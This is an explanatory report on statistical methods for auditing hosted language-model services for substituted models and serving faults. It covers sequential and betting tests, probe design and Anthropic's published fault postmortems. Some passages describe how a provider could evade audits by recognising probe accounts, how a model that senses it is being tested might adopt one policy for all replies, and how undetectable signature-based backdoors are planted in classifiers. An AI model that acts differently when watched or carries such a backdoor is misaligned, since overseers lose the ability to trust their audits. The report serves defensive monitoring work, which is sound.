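A high score means the advertised model would have been unlikely to write the text. Since an unusual temperature shifts the scores of all replies together, the auditor first finds the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. Replies from a substitute model tend to stay improbable after this adjustment. The auditor then counts the replies that score above 3.

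The auditor raises an alarm only when the number of improbable replies exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor generates replies under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings, simulates many honest audits with each, and picks a number high enough to keep false alarms at or below 5 percent under every combination. For audits of 200 requests, the threshold was between 5 and 8 improbable replies.

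The researchers tried 16 combinations of advertised model, substitute and request type, with 10 percent of requests substituted. In 13 of them, 200 requests gave a detection probability of at least 69 percent, and the median was 99 percent. Across 26 real services that appeared honest, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9 percent. Leaving out the repetition settings would have raised the rate for one developer's own service to 27 percent.

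More requests helped in most of the weaker cases. For example, doubling them to 400 raised detection of one older Qwen release from 33 to 62 percent on short replies. But for long replies from the same release on its developer's platform, detection never exceeded 7 percent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. The newer model rarely gave those replies a low probability, so q was close to zero and extra requests made almost no difference.

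The researchers also ran an adapted version of model equality testing with a threshold that tolerated the same range of settings. With 200 requests, it detected none of the 10 percent substitutions. That test used only two replies per prompt, but a separate check with ten per prompt also detected nothing, even at 25 percent substitution. So a threshold based on one reference setting can wrongly flag honest providers, while one that covers many settings can leave the test unable to detect substitutions. *API-TAIL* largely avoids this trade-off, but only for models whose weights the auditor can download. KBF and IRIS need only the official service, so they also work for closed models.

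### A tracker with a weak signal

MarginLab, an independent group, runs a public tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab set up the tracker in response to Anthropic's account of its 2025 serving faults. Each day, the agent attempts 50 programming tasks from a public benchmark, and MarginLab records the share it passes.

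These tasks make poor probes for a small decline, because a healthy agent fails many of them. In January 2026, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54 percent across 655 runs in the previous 30 days, against a baseline of 58 percent. In the terms used above, a was 42 percent, and the apparent fault raised the failure rate to only 46 percent.

A single day's result could not have revealed such a change. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, which describes a later version of the tracker, reports that a change must be about 13.8 points to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, 4.8 points with 350, and 2.3 points with 1,400.

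If the 58 percent baseline were exact, the margin with 655 runs would be about 3.8 points, and the 4-point fall would be barely significant. But the baseline was also measured. If it came from another 655 runs, the margin on the difference would be 5.4 points, and the fall could easily be chance.

To see how many runs the tracker needed, take the usual two-sided test, which allows 5 percent false alarms in total for rises and falls, and aim to catch a real 4-point drop 80 percent of the time. With a known baseline, the number is

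n = (1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42) + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46))² / 0.04²

or about 1,200 runs, which would take 24 days at 50 a day. With 655 runs, the chance of catching the drop is about 55 percent. If the baseline is uncertain too, the auditor needs about 2,400 runs before the change and another 2,400 after it.

Critics raised this problem when the January figures circulated online. A researcher who co-authored SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark in the same family, recommended using 300 tasks instead of 50 and running the whole set five or ten times a day. He also said that overloaded servers could cause some of the variation. Others replied that a tracker should detect any decline caused by overload, since customers experience it too. Another commenter noted that MarginLab always used the latest release of Claude Code, so an update to the agent could look like a change in the model. The tracker's developer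 agreed that the daily figures were not very useful and said that larger samples were expensive.

A member of the Claude Code team said that on 26 January an error entered the agent's harness (the software that connects the model to files and tools), and that the team rolled it back on 28 January. This supports MarginLab's decision to test the whole product, because probes sent directly to the model would have missed the error. It does not confirm the 30-day decline. Two days supply about 100 of the 655 runs, so the error would have had to lower the pass rate of those runs by about 26 points to explain the whole fall.

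### Choosing better probes

When p is much smaller than a, the approximation for n simplifies to

n ≈ 10.8 × a(1 − a) / [p²(q − a)²]

A good probe therefore has a low a and a high q. Halving a roughly halves the number of probes needed, while halving q roughly quadruples it. In the example with a 1 percent fault and a 2 percent background rate, lowering q from 1 to 0.5 raises the number from 2,700 to about 10,300.

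How the auditor marks replies affects both rates. Exact matching doesn't work for long texts, even with the model's randomness turned off. Cai and colleagues sent 100 ordinary chat prompts to several hosted services with randomness off, and the replies never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model. Fang and colleagues ask for a single number and accept answers close to the stored one, such as a boiling point within 3°C. A wider tolerance lowers a, but it also lowers q because more of a substitute's answers will pass.

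Question difficulty involves a similar compromise. When Fang and colleagues asked about common facts, other models gave the genuine model's answer 78 to 96 percent of the time, so q was low. With very obscure facts, the genuine model repeated its stored answer only 39 to 45 percent of the time, so a was above one half. To find useful questions between these extremes, Fang and colleagues screen for consistent answers and, for most models, also discard questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way.

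A coding tracker could screen its tasks too. If a healthy agent passed 98 percent of them and a fault lowered this to 94 percent, about 140 runs, instead of 1,200, would detect the 4-point drop 80 percent of the time. But a slightly damaged agent may still pass every easy task, so the auditor would need to try the tasks on a deliberately weakened agent and keep the ones it fails.

Screening works only for the substitutions the auditor anticipates. Questions chosen for a strong model expose a weak one, because the weak model has less knowledge. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the small GPT-4.1-nano failed 72 to 79 percent of the questions stored for the flagship models. The flagships failed only 17 to 21 percent of the questions stored for GPT-4.1-nano, which itself failed 7.3 percent of them. In ten of the 13 substitutions that the audit missed, a more expensive model replaced GPT-4.1-nano.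 Few providers would have a reason to make that substitution deliberately, but a routing error could cause it.

Screening also makes *a* look lower than it is. Some questions pass because the genuine model happened to answer them consistently during screening, and it will answer some of them differently next time. The auditor therefore has to measure *a* with fresh replies after screening. The auditor also has to remeasure it from time to time, because the genuine service changes. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues retested 11 models on questions about six months old. Ten still matched their original results, but the mismatch rate for GLM-5 had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 percent. An auditor who relied on the old figure would have accused an honest GLM-5 reseller.

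## How quickly can continuous probing raise an alarm?

An auditor who probes a service continuously can usually raise an alarm within hundreds or thousands of probes after a fault begins. The delay depends mainly on how often a healthy model fails the probes. Repeating the tests described so far doesn't work, because each limits the chance of a false alarm for only one look at the results.

### Why a one-off test cannot be repeated daily

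Suppose an auditor tests a healthy service every day, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79 percent.

The auditor could lower the daily limit to 0.17 percent, one thirtieth of 5 percent, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole month at or below 5 percent. But the test still treats each day separately, so it can't combine weak evidence from several days. With 100 probes a day and a background failure rate of 2 percent, an alarm requires at least eight failures in one day. If a fault raises the failure rate to 3 percent, that happens on only about one day in a hundred.

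Pooling the results and checking the growing total gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold at every check. In *SLICE*, Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026) measured this effect in simulated audits of partial substitution, recalculating a 90 percent confidence interval for the substituted share after each of 300 replies. An interval calculated once should miss the true share about 10 percent of the time. In the worst case for each of their two prompts, the repeatedly updated interval missed it at some point in 66 and 70 percent of runs.

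### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. The auditor keeps a running score that compares two explanations: the service is healthy and fails at rate a, or it is faulty and fails at rate f. The score starts at zero, and after each probe the auditor adds

ln(f/a) if the service fails the probe

ln[(1 − f)/(1 − a)] if it passes

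When a is 2 percent and f is 3 percent, a failure adds 0.405 to the score and a pass subtracts 0.0103. The auditor stops when the score reaches an upper or lower limit. At the upper limit the auditor raises an alarm, and at the lower limit the auditor clears the service. For a 5 percent chance of each kind of error, the limits are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and −2.94.

By Wald's approximations, this sequential test takes about 1,200 probes on average if the service is faulty and about 1,400 if it is healthy. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes about 2,600. A sequential test can by chance run longer than 2,600 probes, but no test with the same error rates has a lower average at either of the two failure rates. The sequential test is a good choice for a single decision, such as whether to sign a contract with a reseller.

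The test is less suited to monitoring because it assumes that the service was either healthy or faulty from the first probe. If the auditor drops the lower limit and lets the test run, the score will be around −19 after 10,000 probes of a healthy service. If a fault then begins, the score will take roughly 8,800 more probes just to return to zero.

### Cumulative sum charts

The cumulative sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

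new score = max(0, old score + amount for this probe)

The amounts are the same as in Wald's test. While the service is healthy, the score stays near zero, with occasional short climbs. Once a fault begins, the score tends to rise, and the auditor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

There is no verdict of "healthy", and a chart that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. The auditor therefore chooses an average number of probes between false alarms instead of a 5 percent error rate. Setting the threshold to the natural logarithm of that number is always safe. The delay between the start of the fault and the alarm is then approximately

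delay ≈ ln(average probes between false alarms) / I

where I is the information per probe, the average amount that each probe adds to the score once the fault is active:

I = f × ln(f/a) + (1 − f) × ln[(1 − f)/(1 − a)]

Suppose the auditor accepts one false alarm per million probes. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, so for a fault that raises the failure rate from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, I is 0.0164 and the delay is about 840 probes. For a fault that raises the rate from 2 to 3 percent, I is only 0.0022 and the delay is about 6,200 probes. Both faults add one percentage point, but the second takes longer to detect because there are many more background failures. In 840 probes, the first fault produces about nine failures, compared with fewer than one for a healthy service. In 6,200 probes, the second produces about 187, compared with 125.

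At 1,000 probes a day, these delays are less than a day and about six days. At 50 a day, they are 17 days and four months.

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 140 probes to the shorter delay and 1,040 to the longer one. By comparison, the last section's fixed-length audit of 2,700 probes would raise a false alarm roughly every 54,000 probes if run back to back on a healthy service.

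The formula sets a higher threshold than necessary for small faults like these. A threshold of 13.8 guarantees at least a million probes between false alarms on average, but the true average is far higher when each probe carries so little information. An auditor can use simulation to find a lower threshold, which would cut the delays to roughly 500 and 3,000 probes.

A cumulative sum chart works best when the service starts out healthy and the auditor knows *a* well and has a reasonable idea of how large a fault to look for. A chart designed for a rise from 2 to 3 percent climbs on average only if the true failure rate exceeds about 2.5 percent, so it could take a very long time to catch a fault that raises the rate to 2.4 percent. If the healthy rate is really 2.6 percent, the chart will climb even when nothing is wrong. The healthy rate can also drift, as GLM-5's did, so the auditor has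 to keep remeasuring it on a trusted copy.

### Betting against a healthy service

The third method treats the audit as a series of bets. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a bettor who buys a test statistic at a price equal to its average value when nothing is wrong. After each observation, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by the statistic's actual value divided by that price, and the bettor stakes all of it again. No strategy can make money on average if nothing is wrong, so a large gain is evidence of a problem.

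For probes that a service either passes or fails, the bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each probe:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + b × (x − a)]

Here x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The auditor must choose the stake, b, from the range 0 to 1/a before seeing the result. If the service fails at rate a, the factor in brackets averages 1. If it fails less often, the factor averages less than 1, so an auditor who is unsure of the background rate can safely use an upper confidence limit for a.

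The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance of ever raising an alarm on a healthy service to 1/20, or 5 percent, however long the audit runs. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every probe, stop early, or continue after an inconclusive result without raising this limit. Statisticians call such a wealth process an e-process, and tests based on it "anytime-valid".

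With a at 2 percent and a stake of 0.51, a failure multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a pass multiplies it by 0.99. Wald's test for a 3 percent failure rate uses the same factors but adds their logarithms instead of multiplying. A stake of 0.51 is also the best choice if the faulty rate really is 3 percent because, as Cortinovis and colleagues explain, the likelihood ratio for the true alternative makes the logarithm of wealth grow fastest on average. That average growth per observation is the information I in the delay formula, and at that speed the wealth takes about 1,350 probes to reach 20.

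An auditor who doesn't know how large the fault is can adjust the stake based on earlier results, or divide the starting wealth among several stakes. Betting is therefore useful when nobody has specified the fault in advance, or when any of several people watching the results might want to stop.

Long healthy periods drain the bettor's wealth, which causes the same problem as in Wald's test. One solution is to start a new bettor with a wealth of 1 before every probe and add up the wealth of all the bettors. On a healthy service, the expected total equals the number of probes sent so far. If the auditor raises an alarm when the total reaches a million, false alarms are at least a million probes apart on average. A cumulative sum chart in effect tracks the logarithm of only the richest bettor's wealth, so the logarithm of a million is a safe threshold for it too.

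### Sequential tests on language models

Zhang and colleagues tried both betting and Wald's test with IRIS, their random-digit audit. They simulated a provider that advertised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but sent 30 percent of requests to a different model, and they capped each audit at 200 queries. The betting test took an average of 28 queries to detect another size of Qwen3 and 68 to detect a more distinct model. It detected each substitute more than 99 percent of the time. When the provider sent every request to the substitute, the averages fell to 8 and 17 queries.

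Both tests allowed false alarms in up to 5 percent of honest audits. The actual rates were 0.45 percent for the betting test and 2.35 percent for Wald's test. The betting test's rate was so far below the limit because the limit covers audits of any length, and these ended after 200 queries. But the betting test detected the same model at a slightly different temperature in fewer than 1 percent of audits, so the option to stop early rarely saved any queries in that case.

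The betting test took about as many queries as Zhang and colleagues' fixed-length audit, but they prefer to fix the number in advance so that a customer can see and contest the price of an audit before sending any queries. They suggest that the two approaches can be combined by using the planned number as the maximum length of a sequential test.

Cortinovis and colleagues went further in October 2026 and used betting to estimate the substituted share as the audit runs. Their method, SLICE, considers every whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 as a candidate share and places a separate bet against each. When a reply arrives, the auditor also collects ten fresh replies from a trusted copy of the advertised model and ten from the suspected substitute. For each candidate share, the auditor mixes these in that proportion to get ten replies that a provider with that share might have sent.

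The auditor then scores all eleven replies. The score estimates how much better the current best guess of the share explains a reply than the candidate does. Each bettor's wealth is multiplied by

(score of the real reply) / (average score of all eleven replies)

If the candidate share is correct, the real reply is statistically interchangeable with the other ten, so this ratio averages 1 no matter how poor the score is. A poor score slows the audit down but doesn't cause extra false alarms. When a bettor's wealth reaches 10, the auditor rules out that bettor's candidate share, and the remaining shares form a 90 percent confidence interval that is valid at every step. The auditor detects substitution when it rules out a share of zero.

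Cortinovis and colleagues tested SLICE on real replies from the 8-billion- and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, mixed in known proportions. They compared it with the ordinary IRIS interval and their own betting version of IRIS. The ranges in this table cover the two prompts, and the error figures are for the worst of the three shares of substituted replies they tried.

| Method | Median queries to rule out honest service, 10% substituted | Same, 30% substituted | Runs in which the interval ever missed the true share |
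|---|---|---|---|
| SLICE | 16–17 | 5 | 8–9% |
| Betting version of IRIS | 73–81 | 21–23 | 6–7% |
| Ordinary IRIS interval, rechecked after every reply | 21–24 | 4 | 66–70% |

SLICE is faster than the betting version of IRIS because it takes account of which string the model returned, while IRIS records only whether a reply looks unusual for the advertised model. When the true share was 10 percent, the SLICE interval was about nine percentage points wide after 300 replies.

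These two models are unusually easy to tell apart. When asked for eight random digits, the smaller one gave the same string 95 percent of the time, and the larger one never gave it in 28,000 tries. The method needs 20 reference replies for every audited one, on top of the 20,000 that Cortinovis and colleagues used to build the score for each prompt. It covers only mixtures of the two chosen models, so it has little power to detect a third. SLICE suits an auditor who already suspects a particular substitute and wants to know how much traffic it handles.

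### When a fixed length is better

A sequential test can do badly when the auditor has few observations. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied resellers that answer the first turns of a conversation with the genuine model and then switch to a cheaper one. At each later turn, the auditor sends the same conversation to the official model several times and ranks the reseller's reply among the official replies by how much it resembles the genuine model's output. A reply that ranks as the least similar gets a low p-value, meaning it would be surprising from an honest reseller.

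Tian combined the p-values from successive turns in two ways. One was Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms and tests the total once, after a fixed number of turns. The other was a martingale test, a betting test in which the bettor's expected wealth stays constant if the reseller is honest.

| Audit | Detection with fixed length | Detection with martingale |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models, 4 turns, 4 official replies per turn | 82% | 9% |
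| Local models, 8 turns, 8 reference replies per turn, every turn substituted | 100% | 96% |
| The same, with each turn substituted half the time | 78% | 34% |
| Local models, 12 turns, 4 reference replies per turn | 100% | 93% |

The short audit went so badly because no single turn can provide strong evidence with only four official replies, which makes the martingale's wealth grow slowly. Suppose the reseller's reply ranks last among the five at every turn. A typical p-value is then about 0.1. Four of these in a row give a combined p-value of 0.018 by Fisher's method, well under the 5 percent limit, but they bring the martingale's wealth to only about 3.4, and it has to reach 20. More turns and more official replies both help.

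Part of the difference comes from allowing the auditor to stop at any time, which is of little use in an audit of four turns. Tian therefore recommends fixing the length in advance. The comparison used only a martingale that spreads its wealth over many possible stakes, and a better-chosen stake might narrow the gap. An auditor could also carry the wealth over from one conversation to the next, combining many short audits into one long one.

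### Dodge's plan for changing the rate of inspection

All of these methods decide when to raise an alarm, but past results can also determine how much to check. In 1943, the American engineer Harold Dodge designed a plan for inspecting goods on a production line. Mikami, in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, gives its aim as holding the percentage of defective units in the accepted product down to a chosen low figure. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out the steps:

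1. Inspect every unit until a chosen number in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a chosen fraction of the units.
3. On finding a defect, go back to inspecting every unit.

Suppose the inspector requires 100 good units in a row and then checks one unit in ten at random. If one unit in 1,000 is defective, the inspector checks 11 percent of production overall. The figure rises to 23 percent if one in 100 is defective, and to 95 percent if one in 20 is. If the inspector replaces every defective unit found, the long-run share of defective units reaching customers never exceeds about 1.1 percent, whatever the defect rate.

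An auditor of a language model could probe heavily after each software update, cut back after a clean run, and return to heavy probing after a failure. This works well for accidental faults, as long as healthy models almost never fail the probes. If healthy models fail 2 percent of probes, the plan above would check 46 percent of the units, just as it would on a production line with 2 percent defects. Dodge's limit on defects doesn't carry over, because a failed probe reveals a fault without correcting any user's reply.

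The 1.1 percent limit also depends on statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as each unit having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. A manufacturer who can see which stage the inspection has reached can break this assumption by making good units during full inspection and bad ones during sampling.

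In the example, the manufacturer makes 100 good units, sees the inspector switch to sampling, and then makes only defective ones. On average, the inspector catches the tenth, after nine have gone out. The manufacturer then makes another 100 good units and repeats the cycle. Nine of every 110 units reach customers defective, or 8.2 percent, which is over seven times the limit that holds under statistical control. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, though not the one Dodge specified. Derman and colleagues later worked out the limits for versions that change what the inspector does after finding a defect during sampling.

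A cheating provider could do the same if it can recognise the auditor's account and count its probes. It would serve the genuine model while probing is heavy and start substituting another model once the number of probes falls. To prevent this, the auditor can keep the rate constant or spread the probes over many accounts so that the provider cannot see the change in rate.

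## What if the fault comes in bursts or reaches only some users?

An auditor can easily miss a fault that comes in bursts or reaches only some users, even with enough probes to catch the same number of bad replies if they were spread evenly over the traffic. The remedy is to spread the probes over time, accounts and types of request. Three faults at Anthropic in 2025 show how uneven real faults can be.

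### The 2025 faults in Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three makes of AI chip and sells access both directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change in how the system shared work among servers sent more requests to the wrong type of server, and the share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages were likely to go to the same type of server as the first request. Some users therefore got repeated poor replies while others noticed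 nothing. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, and the fix reached the last platform on 18 September.

The second fault came from a configuration error on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

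The third fault also began in late August, when new code for choosing each token exposed a bug in the TPU compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chip processes together). The engineers had removed a December 2024 workaround that hid the bug because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

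Anthropic was already running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releasing changes to a small group first. These checks missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the tests' sensitivity, q, was low. The company also said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported, and the reports they received were contradictory because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

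Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. An auditor can run known-answer probes the same way without the privacy problem, because the auditor wrote the conversations.

### The chance of catching a burst

Suppose an auditor sends probes at random moments, at an average rate of λ per hour. A fault lasts d hours and affects a share s of requests. The number of probes sent during the burst follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent random events, with a mean of λd. Each of those probes has a chance s of meeting the fault and, if it does, a chance q of failing. The number of failures is therefore also Poisson, with a mean of λdsq. A Poisson count with mean μ is zero with probability exp(−μ), so the chance of at least one failure is

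1 − exp(−λdsq)

Consider an auditor who sends ten probes an hour during a two-hour burst, with q = 1. If the fault affects 16 percent of requests, the auditor expects 3.2 failures and has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one. If it affects 0.8 percent, the auditor expects 0.16 failures and has a 15 percent chance of seeing at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 187 probes an hour.

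Bursts this short do happen. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports two incidents in January that lasted about two hours in total, after mismatched settings overloaded some of the company's servers.

If probes arrive at random moments, the chance of catching a fault depends only on the product λdsq, so a two-hour burst at 16 percent is as easy to catch as a 40-hour fault at 0.8 percent. If an auditor instead sends the day's 240 probes in one quick batch, the chance of catching the two-hour burst is only about 8 percent, because the batch has to land inside it.

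The early routing fault misdirected a small share of requests for 24 days. If every misdirected probe had failed, ten probes an hour would have had a 95 percent chance of revealing the fault within 37 hours. If only one in twenty had failed, because the model usually answered correctly anyway, reaching the same chance would have taken 31 days.

Background failures make short bursts harder to catch. Suppose a healthy service fails 2 percent of probes, and the auditor divides the day into two-hour periods and raises an alarm after three failures in any period. A 16 percent burst that fills one period would trigger the alarm about 69 percent of the time, and a healthy service would trigger it about once every ten days.

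### Probes from the same account or session

Sticky routing sends every request in a session to the same servers, so repeated probes in one session add almost no independent evidence. Suppose 0.8 percent of sessions go to the wrong servers, and every probe in them fails. An auditor who sends 100 probes in a single session has a 0.8 percent chance of catching the fault, compared with 55 percent if each probe is sent in a separate session.

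Usually the probes in a session or account are only partly alike. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss with the design effect, which Leslie Kish described in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to model evaluation. If the auditor sends m probes from each account, the design effect is

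1 + (m − 1)ρ

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between accounts. It is 0 if results from one account are no more alike than results from different accounts, and 1 if each account's probes all pass or all fail. Dividing the number of probes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent probes that would estimate the failure rate equally well.

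If 20 accounts each send 50 probes and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 1,000 probes are worth about 93 independent ones. Two probes from each of 500 accounts would be worth 833. Sending more from the original 20 accounts hardly helps, because their probes can never be worth more than 20/0.2, or 100, independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for people's ratings of model replies, where a single group of ratings is never worth more than 1/ρ independent ratings.

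The effective sample size shrinks further when some accounts send more probes than others. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives a formula for this. If the 20 accounts still average 50 probes but the standard deviation is also 50, the design effect rises to 20.8, and the 1,000 probes provide only as much information as 48 independent probes.

Repeating a question, or rewording it slightly, has a similar effect. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 replies to each of 120 prompts and found a ρ of 0.258, so the 2,400 replies carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each rule supplies about 45 questions. With ρ at about 0.9, the whole benchmark is equivalent to only about 130 independent questions, and the margin of error is six times wider than a simple calculation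 gives. Repetition does less harm when the auditor sends the same questions to a trusted copy and compares the two, because a hard question is hard for both. *Who Gets Named* compares models this way.

All the probes in an audit can also be related. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that infers it is being tested and adopts a single policy for all its replies. Further queries then mostly reveal the same policy again.

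Effective sample size is only a rough guide to the chance of catching a fault. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that the same data can have several effective sizes. In one experiment, 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for locating the median and 621 for locating the 95th percentile. For detection, it is better to calculate the chance directly. If the fault reaches a share u of accounts and spoils a share w of their requests, an auditor who sends m probes from each of b accounts catches it with probability

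1 − {1 − u[1 − (1 − wq)^m]}^b

The part in square brackets is the chance that m probes reveal the fault in an account that has it.

Vets face the same problem when a disease infects only some herds, and only some of the animals in them. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland* calculates that if the disease infects 5 percent of herds and 30 percent of the animals in those herds, inspectors need to test nine animals from each of 62 herds to be 95 percent confident of detecting it. With the same percentages and q = 1, an auditor needs nine probes from each of 62 accounts, or 558 in all. If every probe came from a different account, 199 would be enough. If about 558 probes came from only ten accounts, the chance of detection would be 40 percent, because the fault has a 60 percent chance of reaching none of those accounts.

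The auditor can't know ρ in advance because it depends on the fault. Anthropic's routing fault persisted across a user's messages, while its compiler fault could affect one request and not an identical one. A sensible default is to use a new session for most probes and spread them across as many accounts as practical.

### Dividing probes among groups of requests

Probes chosen at random can miss a small group of requests entirely. If a region has 1 percent of the traffic, 200 random probes will miss it 13 percent of the time. An auditor can prevent this by stratifying, which means dividing requests into groups, called strata, and fixing the number of probes for each. Useful groupings for a model service include account type, region, hardware, prompt length, tool use, language and hour of the day.

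The company that sells a customer access also matters, as the routing fault shows. The last column assumes independent probes and q = 1.

| Requests to Sonnet 4 | Share sent to the wrong servers | Probes for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, from 5 August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Overall, in the worst hour | 16% | 18 |
| Through Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Through Google's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | over 748,000 |

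The other two faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. An auditor who had bought access only through Google would have found neither fault, a result that would have been correct for Google's customers but would not have shown whether Anthropic's own customers were affected.

Catching a 1 percent fault with 95 percent confidence takes 299 probes, and covering every group separately takes 299 for each group. Engineers who test data-centre networks have the same problem when they look for one faulty link among many paths. In simulations for *SpraySense* (2026), finding a link that lost 1 percent of its packets (small units of data) took about 1 million probe packets in a network with 8 top-level switches and 7.9 million in one with 64.

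Testing every combination of features separately takes even more probes. Three types of hardware, four regions, three prompt lengths, five languages, and requests with or without tools make 360 combinations, which would need 107,640 probes at 299 each. But one probe can count towards several groups. If the auditor spreads 7,176 probes evenly over these categories and the 24 hours of the day, each hour gets 299, each language gets about 1,435, and each pairing of a language with a prompt length gets about 478. This plan is likely to catch a 1 percent fault in any one of those groups. It would probably miss a 1 percent fault that needs one exact combination of all five features, because each combination gets only about 20 probes, enough to catch the fault 18 percent of the time.

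Outside auditors can stratify probes by prompt length and language, but not by chip or batch size, both of which affected Anthropic's compiler fault. To cover different chips and batch sizes, they have to rely on sending probes at many different times. The developer, however, can direct probes to particular servers.

The simplest way to divide probes among groups of requests is by share of traffic. Giving a small group more than its share makes sense if faults there would do more harm or are more likely, for instance because its servers have just had a software update. Suppose requests that use tools make up 10 percent of traffic and the auditor has 1,000 probes. A proportional split gives tool use 100 probes, which would have a 63 percent chance of catching a fault that affects 1 percent of those requests. An equal split gives each group 500 probes. This raises the chance for tool use to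 99.3 percent and lowers the chance of catching a similar fault in the other requests only from 99.99 to 99.3 percent.

Swedish vets made a similar choice when they surveyed sheep herds for a type of salmonella. According to *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae*, about 80 percent of herds had 30 sheep or fewer, but clearing an infection cost much more in large herds. So the vets selected 237 small herds and 237 large ones.

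An auditor who divides probes this way must weight each group's failure rate by its share of traffic when estimating the overall rate. If the service fails 1 percent of 500 tool-use probes and 4 percent of 500 others, the raw average is 2.5 percent. Since tool use is a tenth of the traffic, the correct estimate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4, or 3.7 percent. Leaving any group unprobed is also unwise, because a cheating provider could substitute a cheaper model there without risk.

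### Faults that need a particular condition

Some faults appear only after a specific sequence of events. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one from 2026. On 26 March, the company changed Claude Code to delete the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, in order to save money. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic didn't catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or its own staff's use of the product. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

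Probes that each ask one question in a new session can never trigger a fault that appears only in resumed sessions, however many the auditor sends. Similarly, English probes could never reveal garbled Japanese replies. Once the auditor knows what condition triggers the fault, a few probes are enough. If 30 percent of probes in resumed sessions failed, nine of them would catch the fault 96 percent of the time.

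The hard part is thinking of the condition that triggers the fault. A developer can go through each software change, ask what would activate the new code, and write probes that do so. The March change had a one-hour limit by design, so its programmers could have tested a session that had been idle for longer. Auditors outside the company can look for patterns in users' complaints. Anthropic says that users' reports, including specific examples it could reproduce, allowed it to find and fix the spring 2026 problems.

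Wider coverage also helps with faults that can't be linked to an obvious condition. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude Code to keep its messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 percent drop on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

### Conditions that nobody can guess

Someone who wants to hide a fault can make it appear only under a condition that no auditor will ever meet. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the model's output. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model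 on ordinary applications and finds it accurate. The company can then sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as different last digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

The construction uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the answer changes. Otherwise, the classifier works normally. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. For example, if one input in 2^128 carried a valid signature, a billion random probes would have about a 3 in 10^30 chance of hitting one.

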